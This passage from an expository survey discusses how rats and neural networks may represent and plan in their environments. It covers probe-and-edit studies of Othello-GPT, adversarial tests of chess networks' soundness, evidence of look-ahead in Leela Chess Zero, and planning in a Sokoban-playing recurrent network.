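A test of planning would have to change a particular sequence while a rat is choosing, for example by blocking replays of the left arm but not the right. Jensen and colleagues' model predicts that artificially triggering a replay of the left arm would make the rat more likely to turn left if it expects food there, and less likely if it has learned that the food is gone. If the rat turned left in both cases, the replay would be causing the turn directly rather than representing an option that the rat evaluates.

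A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the route may be computed outside the hippocampus. In *REMI*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) propose that planning happens mainly in grid cells, neurons in a neighbouring region that fire at regularly spaced points across an area. Place cells would recall the goal and fill in what the animal can expect to sense along the way. Their model predicts that blocking signals from the grid cells' region to the hippocampus would impair navigation to a goal, and that blocking signals in the other direction would make planning less accurate.

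## Reading and editing the board inside networks trained on game moves

Researchers can change a single representation far more precisely in an artificial network than in a rat's brain. Some of the clearest examples come from small networks trained to predict moves in board games.

### A network that never sees a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but it records only the squares played, and a disc can change colour many times after being placed.

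In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on such lists. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square that starts empty. Its training included no description of the board, the rules or which squares were neighbours.

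One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games between expert players. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had just memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

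The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which take a single weighted sum for each answer, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with one extra layer of their own were wrong only 1.7% of the time when reading from the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, so the trained network, rather than the probe, must do most of the computation that turns moves into a board state.

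### Changing one disc

To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed one disc on it and left the list of moves alone. A game one move old is enough to show what such an edit should do. In their notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black opens at C5 and encloses the white disc on D5, which turns black. White's only remaining disc is on E4, so white's next move must enclose a black disc between E4 and the disc it places. Suppose a researcher then changes D5 on the network's internal board from black back to white.

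| Board | Squares where white can legally play |
|---|---|
| Real board | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited board, with D5 white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 is no longer legal because the only disc it would have enclosed, D5, is now white. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because white can use D5 to enclose the black discs next to it. If the internal board guides the predictions, the network should stop predicting C6 and start predicting the three new moves, even though its input moves are unchanged.

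The edit works backwards from the probe. The researcher takes the activations x that follow the latest move, applies the probe p, and measures the error L between its reading and the desired board B′. The activations then shift slightly in the direction that reduces this error:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The probe stays fixed, and α sets the size of each shift. After enough shifts, the probe classifies D5 as white, and the next layer computes its output from the edited activations. The researchers have to repeat the edit at every later layer. In one of their examples, the layer after the edit restored the original disc, probably because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit.

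Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced boards a legal game could reach and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. For each edited board, they counted wrongly predicted moves and missed moves. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. The board in the one-move example is unreachable because black cannot play C5 without flipping D5. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for an unreachable board, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from its internal board.

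### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network represents the board linearly. It labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form because their linear probes, which used the black and white categories, had failed.

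This code suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once each disc counts as mine or yours. It also explains why the earlier probes failed. Converting "mine" to "black" depends on whose turn it is, so the answer has to be reversed after every move, which a single weighted sum cannot do. A probe may therefore fail even when the network contains the information, because the researchers chose the wrong labels for it.

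The discovery made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector at each layer, such as the direction for "D5 is mine", instead of shifting the activations many times. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good a result as the earlier method achieved. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding, even in a version of the network with only one layer.

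In 2024 Adam Karvonen extended the result to chess. He trained networks on written records of games, and probes could recover both the position of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from the networks. In *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues tried the same approach on poker, where some cards are hidden. Their probe identified the type of hand a player held about 98% of the time, and its estimates of the player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the chances found by simulation. But they made no edits to test whether the network used either kind of information.

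### The same moves on different boards

The board in Othello-GPT is a state model. It is harder to say whether the network also has a transition model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) helps separate the two by defining a game as a starting board, a rule V that determines which moves are legal on a given board, and a rule U that determines what board results from a given move.

To predict a legal move, a network only has to work out the current board from past moves, which takes something like U, and then apply V to that board. To look ahead, it would also have to apply U to a move nobody has made yet. A network could predict legal moves without being able to look ahead, much as Grush's emulator could track a moving arm without ever running offline.

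Some evidence suggests that Othello-GPT represents individual changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs the latest move had flipped, and removing the "flipped" signal for a disc changed the predicted moves roughly as if the disc had not flipped. The old board plus the flips would give the new board, so this looks like one step of an update. But an eight-layer transformer cannot perform up to 60 such updates in sequence, so it has to combine information from many past moves at once. How it does this is only partly known.

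Chawla and colleagues tested the role of U by training each network on two games. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. If white encloses three black discs in a row, ordinary Othello turns all three white, while the variant leaves the middle one black. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

If the list of moves could come from either game, the best prediction is a mixture of the predictions for each game. Suppose the two games are equally likely, and ordinary Othello allows eight moves while the variant allows ten. A move that is legal only in ordinary Othello should get a probability of 0.5/8, or about 6%. A move that is legal in both should get 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or about 11%. The trained networks' predictions were very close to the best possible.

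The network mostly used one board representation for both games instead of keeping a separate one for each. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit boards in the variant almost as well as a probe trained on the variant. The representations differed mainly on squares whose contents were likely to differ between the two games. In the fourth and fifth layers, a small group of components combined the evidence about which game was in progress and passed it on.

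Chawla and colleagues then pushed this group towards one game or the other while the list of moves was still ambiguous. They measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games went to those legal in ordinary Othello. This share was 48% without any change, 68% when they pushed towards ordinary Othello, and 1% when they pushed towards the variant. Pushing on a similar component outside the group had no effect.

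Another variant, which removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them, gave a different result. Move sequences that are legal in both this variant and the ordinary game are so rare that only about 19 of 20 million training games would still be ambiguous after ten moves. On such sequences, the network represented the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%, so it was in effect applying only the ordinary rules.

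These experiments show that what the network infers about the rules affects how it interprets past moves. This is closer to a transition model than anything in the original studies. But Chawla and colleagues specify that by "world model" they mean a representation of the current state, and they do not claim that the network can predict the results of moves not yet made.

### Signs of a broken rule

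In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules of Othello more directly. They sorted illegal moves into three types: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without enclosing any discs, and playing out of turn. Linear probes on the activations of Othello-GPT could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three illegal types apart.

They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z travel from one move to the next:

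d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

The detector compares each distance with the usual one for that point in a game, and gives a move a high score if distances are unusually short from that move on. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 75% when another network, a sparse autoencoder, first broke the activations down into simpler features.

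An illegal move thus leaves a faint trace in the network, and the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap a great deal. Even a perfect detector would not show that the network has a transition model, because the current board and V provide enough information to register that a move doesn't fit. To show that the network represents where a move leads, researchers would have to find the resulting board in the network before the move appears in the list. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to later work.

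### A collection of local rules

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules instead of one general method. According to Cao and colleagues, Lin's group found a neuron that responds after an enclosing move and updates the board representation so that the enclosed discs flip. Other researchers have described many of the network's neurons using short logical conditions on particular squares.

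An earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues fits this view. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut that ignores most of the board can work well. But editing discs in the second half of games still changed the network's predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network did not rely on shortcuts alone.

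The edits are also the best reply to the stronger claim that the network has local rules and no real model of the board. If each rule led straight from a pattern of past moves to a prediction, there would be no single place where changing D5 could remove one legal move and add three others. Local rules could produce this effect if they all wrote to and read from a shared board. An ordinary Othello program also stores a board and checks legality one direction at a time.

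Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a philosophical position between the two. He holds that a system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to the target and supports good predictions, and that such understanding comes in degrees. He argues that trained networks often have it, but that their competence is typically spread over many locally reliable fragments rather than resting on a few general principles. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

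Unlike a general method, a collection of fragments can have gaps, though ordinary games may rarely expose them. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found such gaps in the version of Othello-GPT trained on expert games. As Cao and colleagues report, this version could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

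### Opponents that force illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, searched for gaps in 24 chess networks. They call a network *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. A single illegal choice after any such sequence, however strange, makes the network unsound, but it doesn't have to play well or assign some probability to every legal move. A person playing blindfold would probably fail this standard too.

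The 24 networks were trained on six collections of games, using four training methods on each. Three collections held random games, and three held games played by people or chess programs. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the larger collections chose legal moves at least 99.7% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play black against several adversaries. Every game began with ten moves from the network's own training games, and the adversary always made legal moves.

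The strongest adversary looks ahead. For each legal move it could make, it feeds the resulting sequence to the network and finds the illegal reply with the highest probability. It then makes the move that makes this probability highest. Another adversary makes the move after which a board probe is most wrong, and a third makes the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability. For comparison, the researchers also tried random moves and the moves to which the network gives the highest probability.

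The table gives the share of games in which each adversary succeeded against two of the networks. Both were trained only to predict the next symbol, one on ten million random games and the other on 16 million human games.

| How the adversary chooses its moves | Trained on random games | Trained on human games | Trained on human games, tested after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most probable | 97% | about 39% | 86% |
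| Makes the board probe most wrong | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| Takes the network's least likely move | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| Moves at random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Takes the network's most likely move | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The network trained on random games chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary tests. If its errors were independent, it would make 50 legal moves in a row about 93% of the time. The strongest adversary nevertheless beat it in 97% of games, and beat most of the 24 networks in close to 100%, so average accuracy is a poor measure of worst-case performance.

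These failures include both illegal moves and false endings, where the network predicted that the game was over when it was not. Against the network in the first column, the adversary succeeded through an illegal move in about 45% of games and through a false ending in about half. Both break the rules, but a false ending is weaker evidence that the network has lost track of the pieces.

The network trained on human games seems much sounder at first. Balogh and Jelasity suggest this is because it has learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, which keeps its games close to those in its training data. But when games began with 60 random legal moves, the strongest adversary succeeded in 86% of them. If the network had learned the general rules of chess, its soundness should not depend so much on how a game began.

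Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, found a similar contrast when they trained networks directly to report the full position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. The larger networks all did about equally well on human games, but clear differences remained on random legal games of the same length. Among the smaller networks, recurrent ones, which carry a state forward and update it at every move, did much better than transformers. This makes sense if tracking a board is easier for a network that can apply an update rule repeatedly.

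### An accurate board that the network may not use

Balogh and Jelasity also found that a network could be unsound even when a probe read the board from it accurately. For some networks, they trained the probe and the network together, so that the activations had to encode the board. With the larger collections of games, these probes were almost perfect, but the networks were hardly any sounder. Choosing moves to mislead the probe was often no better than choosing them at random.

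When the probe-misleading adversary did force the network trained this way on human games into an illegal move, the move was legal on the board the probe read only about 2% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, the activations contained a board good enough to rule the move out, but the network still predicted it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes read play little part in the predictions of most of the networks.

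The chess experiments and the edits to Othello-GPT targeted different layers, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The chess probes read the last layer, where a network has nearly finished choosing a move. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their edits in the middle layers, and Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. A chess network might use a board in its middle layers and merely carry a copy of it to the last. Since Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the boards, their results show that a particular readable board can go unused, but not that the networks have no board they use.

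### One board, one kind of output

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is stimulus-decoupled in a modest sense, because the network receives only the names of squares as input and has to infer the board from those moves. But by Gärdenfors's standard the representation is cued, because the moves the network has just read trigger it. Researchers can edit the representation to show a board that those moves would not produce, but none of these experiments shows that the network represents such a board without intervention.

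Whether the board representation is response-decoupled depends on what counts as a response. The state of one square can affect the probability of many different moves. But these are all one kind of output, a prediction of the next symbol, so the representation has little response breadth in Sterelny's sense. It also fails Papineau's criterion, because Othello-GPT has only one task and so nothing like a change of motivation.

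The networks that learned two games come somewhat closer. Chawla and colleagues could change which game's moves the network predicted while barely changing how accurately it represented the board, so the same board can lead to different moves. But the difference comes from the network's information about which rules apply, not from its goal.

None of this requires offline planning. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so a network can predict legal moves perfectly without working out where any of them would lead. But how good a move is depends on what follows it, so researchers looking for planning have to start with networks that play well.

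## Tests for look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a strong open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, which tries out sequences of moves on copies of the board and uses the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Researchers can switch off the search program and play the move to which the network assigns the highest probability after a single pass through its layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays this way.

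The developers trained the network to predict which moves a full search would favour. It could do this by looking ahead or by recognising patterns that usually accompany good moves, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

Leela is a 15-layer transformer that is unusually easy to inspect because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. The network's final score for a move depends only on the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about later moves in the activations for those moves' squares. Leela receives the current board as input, so finding the board in its activations, as researchers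 did in Othello-GPT, would prove little.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They counted every turn by either player as a move, so the third move is the first player's next turn. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since recognizing simple patterns might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela failed, because the researchers would not have known which later moves to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

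In one position, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black has to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file in front of the king. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. Looking ahead would help here because the knight move just loses a knight unless the rook can follow it up.

### From h4 back to g6

To find where Leela stores the information it needs, the researchers made a second version of each board with one small change that affected the best move. A program generated many random changes and kept those that changed Leela's output a lot but the weaker network's very little. In the example, the change was on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king.

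The team used activation patching: they ran Leela on the altered board, copied the activations from one square in one layer, and put them into a run on the original board. They then measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the move's probability.

In the example, h6 mattered most in the early layers because the two boards differed there. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although the rook was still on d4. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, as expected, because the score for the knight move depends directly on it.

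The same sequence appeared in the average over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares not already singled out in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

One attention head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the single attention weight that links those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

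Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do from a given square. The team identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. A rook head, for example, could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king on h8. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. They kept the link to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move.

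The test covered only puzzles with more than three moves, which excludes the example. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These heads probably have simpler uses too, but here they seem to help work out the consequences of a move that hasn't been played. This is closer to a transition model than anything researchers have found in Othello-GPT.

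Finally, the team trained a probe to name the third move. Given the first move's landing square, g6 in the example, it scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third:

P(y) ∝ exp[(U h_y) · (V h_g6)]

Here h_y is the list of activations on square y, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. A second probe of the same form finds the starting square. In the example, the correct landing square is h4 and the correct starting square is d4. Reading from layer 12, the first probe found the correct landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random connections.

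Together these results are good evidence of look-ahead. The probe can decode a particular later move, and interventions on that move's square change the network's choice of current move. The representation of the later move is stimulus-decoupled, because the rook has not yet reached h4, but by Gärdenfors's standard it is cued by the current board.

The link between the probe and the interventions is weaker than in Othello-GPT, where editing a disc produced the new moves that the rules predicted. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said that removing the direction found by the probe often harmed Leela's play, but that random changes did similar harm. The team had no experiment in which inserting a different later move made Leela choose a different first move. He also said that some puzzles showed no effect.

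### Longer lines and different positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth move and the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn counting the present one. A probe could still read the seventh move's landing square better from Leela than from a random network, but its accuracy was low, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of look-ahead. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle.

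These effects depended strongly on the position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles with this pattern. No single head had a strong effect when all three moves landed on different squares (123) or when only the second and third shared a square (122). L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while the head L12H17 mattered more in longer lines without checkmate.

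Some of these mechanisms are fairly general. In puzzles with the pattern 11223, the third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the pattern of the first three, and L12H12 appeared to carry information from the fifth move's square to the first move's. The head therefore seems to respond to the relation between moves, whether early or late in the line. But a general algorithm for looking ahead should not depend so much on whether two moves share a square. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

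### Later moves in a model that draws chess moves

A random network is also a weak baseline for a probe. An opponent's reply may be easy to guess from the board, especially once the first move is known, and a random network may not encode the board in a way that makes guessing easy. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used stronger baselines to study a very different system. They further trained an image generator on pictures of chess puzzles to mark the best move's starting square in blue and its landing square in red. Their best version, trained on three million puzzles, drew the correct move for 56% of new puzzles.

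The researchers probed a version of the network trained on one million puzzles. It was trained to draw only the first move, and they tested whether its activations also contained the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They excluded squares used by earlier moves, because the probe could otherwise succeed by finding the coloured marks. The scores below are average precision, which reaches 100% if the probe always ranks the correct squares first.

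| Information given to the probe | Opponent's reply | Player's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| The board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| The board and the true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Activations before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Activations after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

Probes on the trained model's activations beat the best baseline by about seven points for the reply and six for the follow-up, so the model contains some information about later moves that a simple probe can't get from the board and the first move. But most of the improvement over chance came from information that the baselines also had. These scores aren't comparable with Jenner's 92%, because the puzzles and the measure differ. A similar baseline for Leela would show how much of its probe's success could be matched without the network's activations.

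The probe also doesn't show that the image model uses this information to choose its move. Razlighi and colleagues tested whether a separate video model, which draws its first move and then a continuation with replies, uses future moves to choose the first one. They fixed the frames of the opponent's reply to show either a strong answer to the model's move or a weak one. The first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. The continuation therefore represents future moves but doesn't guide the present one, so it doesn't count as look-ahead.

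However, with one million training puzzles, a video model that learned to draw whole continuations chose the right first move 41.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for one that learned to draw only the first move and the resulting board. Learning to predict what comes next can therefore improve a system's choices even when it doesn't use a prediction while choosing.

### Could Leela be recognising long patterns?

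The main objection to Jenner's interpretation came from a commenter on Jenner's LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The commenter argued that Leela may have learned patterns several moves long. For example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the check.

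A network that worked this way would also need information about h4, so patching that square would make it play worse. The commenter therefore argued that the experiments could not, even in principle, distinguish such patterns from look-ahead. The two kinds of network would behave differently in unfamiliar positions. For example, if no training game had included a bishop blocking this kind of mate, a network that relied on the pattern would still play the knight move, while one that followed the line to its end would find the block.

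Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between learned patterns and a general algorithm. A network could learn the tactic for these exact squares, or for the mirror image as well. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 cannot really protect g6, because moving it exposes the king, and apply this to captures by other pieces. Further generalization leads towards a fully general algorithm. Jenner put Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to its attention heads, which do similar work in many different positions. The commenter answered that even broad patterns are still patterns, and that looking ahead should give near certainty even about a combination the network has never encountered.

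The same critic later tried to test this with composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games and are designed to be hard to guess. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems with only one winning move. Longer mates were not harder for it than shorter ones. Its average estimate of White's chance of winning was around 40% when it chose correctly and around 30% when it chose wrongly. If it had followed a line to a forced mate, its estimate should have been close to 100%.

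Jenner suspected the problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. To avoid this, Jenner's team had discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected problems networks are bad at.

The critic's results are good evidence that Leela has no general procedure for finding forced mates. They don't rule out the limited look-ahead that Jenner's team claimed, and the critic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with some look-ahead. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

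Studies of other networks have also found that the length of a line matters less than one would expect if the networks calculated step by step. Razlighi and colleagues sorted puzzles by how deep a conventional engine had to search before it chose the right move. The video model's accuracy was 69% at a depth of one and 48% at depths of two or three, but still 45% at depths of ten to 30. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a network that imitates human players of a chosen skill level. Raising the skill setting gave later layers more influence on a move, but this shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one.

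### Correct moves that the last layers reject

The composed problems test only Leela's final move, which can hide what happened in earlier layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output stage to the activations at each earlier layer to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end. The researchers called these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 that met filters much like Jenner's, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

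They then repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and so did the single weight in L12H12. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Leela can therefore show signs of look-ahead even when it plays the wrong move, so a wrong move is weak evidence that it did not look ahead.

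The correct moves in these puzzles were mostly checks and captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Leela played a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which usually works in ordinary games. They adjusted the activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

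The training goal does not explain these errors. On the forgotten puzzles, the full search used in training put an average of 93% of its effort on the correct move. The network had learned to prefer safe moves even where its training target would have favoured the sacrifice.

### Does Leela search?

Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead. They chose puzzles with a single best line and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Jenner noted in a post that Leela might consider one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that is usually safe. Jenner still strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines.

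Cruz provides the most direct evidence, from 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's square on one line often raised the probability of the first move on the other line. This suggests that Leela represents later moves on both lines and that each affects the choice. But probabilities add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. Leela may compare the two moves only at the last step, where the move with the highest score is chosen.

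Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that bears more directly on evaluation. In a few hand-made positions, two first moves led to checkmate. Disrupting one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined. A search would produce this result, because a player needs only one winning line. The team did not turn the test into a systematic experiment.

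Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network computes support for different candidate moves largely in parallel. This is compatible with search, but it doesn't require the network to represent what follows each move. In one of their examples, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. A search that reliably checked even one move ahead would have found the mate. Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration.

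The evidence so far supports look-ahead in some positions. Leela also probably represents more than one line at a time in some positions, which is one part of search, but researchers have not shown that it chooses its move by evaluating those lines and comparing the results. The forgotten puzzles suggest that a general preference for safe moves can determine Leela's choice even when it has information about a winning line.

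### What the selected puzzles can show

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles by whether each network solved them, not by what happened inside Leela, so the selection can't have created the effects on the squares of later moves. But because the puzzles were selected, the results show that Leela can use look-ahead, not how often it does. Jenner wrote in the discussion that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions.

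The filter also favoured one kind of tactic. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. An average over the selected puzzles therefore overstates how much a later move typically matters, even among tactical puzzles.

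The probe's 92% accuracy also comes only from puzzles that Leela solved, where it already favours the correct line, so it doesn't measure how often Leela finds that line in a new position. The forgotten puzzles partly remove this restriction, but Sandmann and colleagues still required Leela to play the rest of the line correctly once given the first move. To estimate how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play overall, researchers would have to run the same interventions on positions sampled at random from ordinary games.

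## Tests for planning in networks that solve Sokoban puzzles

Leela learned its moves from a search program, so any look-ahead inside it could be copied from that program. The most closely studied Sokoban network learned from reward alone, so it had no planner to imitate. It is also small enough to trace some of its plans back to individual weights.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in the top right corner, for example, is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it left or down. Even a push that puts a box on a target can make the level unsolvable, if the box blocks a corridor and cuts the player off from the boxes beyond it.

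### A network with no planner built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to plan without any component designed for planning. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), receives a picture of the board and gives a probability for each of the four possible moves. It has three layers between input and output, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using those for that square and its eight neighbours.

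Each of the 32 positions in this list is called a channel, and a channel's values across the board form a map of one quantity. Before every move, the network runs its three layers in order three times, and each pass through all three is called a tick. The numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue a computation it has already started.

Training was model-free, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and solving the level, and a small penalty for every step. Unlike the network of Jensen and colleagues, the DRC had no built-in rollouts or transition model, but it had the built-in advantage of a memory with the same layout as the board.

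After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels with four boxes. A network with a built-in component for imagining future moves solved 84%, and a recurrent network without the board-shaped memory solved 74%. The DRC had trained only with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning system to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and perform better with more computing time. To test the effect of extra time, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the DRC network kept processing the same image. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, which exclude levels that a weaker network could solve.

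Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test with a DRC they trained themselves for two billion steps. It solved 77% of medium levels without extra computation steps. Six extra computation steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 helped slightly less.

Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at taking extra time when it was useful on medium levels, so the forced steps helped less.

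The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing greedy mistakes. Without them, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels that it solved only with extra time.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed levels around this kind of mistake. The player starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor, so the player has to move it out of the way instead. The network needed more extra steps when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridors were two squares long and three when they were 14 squares long.

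This result shows that distant squares affect the first move, but not that the network represents a route. Working backwards from the end of the corridor would explain it, but so would almost any process that depends on the far end, because each update passes information mainly between neighbouring squares and information therefore takes longer to cross a longer corridor.

### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. The trained network does this even though every step reduces its reward. The researchers call this pacing and think the network does it to give itself more computing time.

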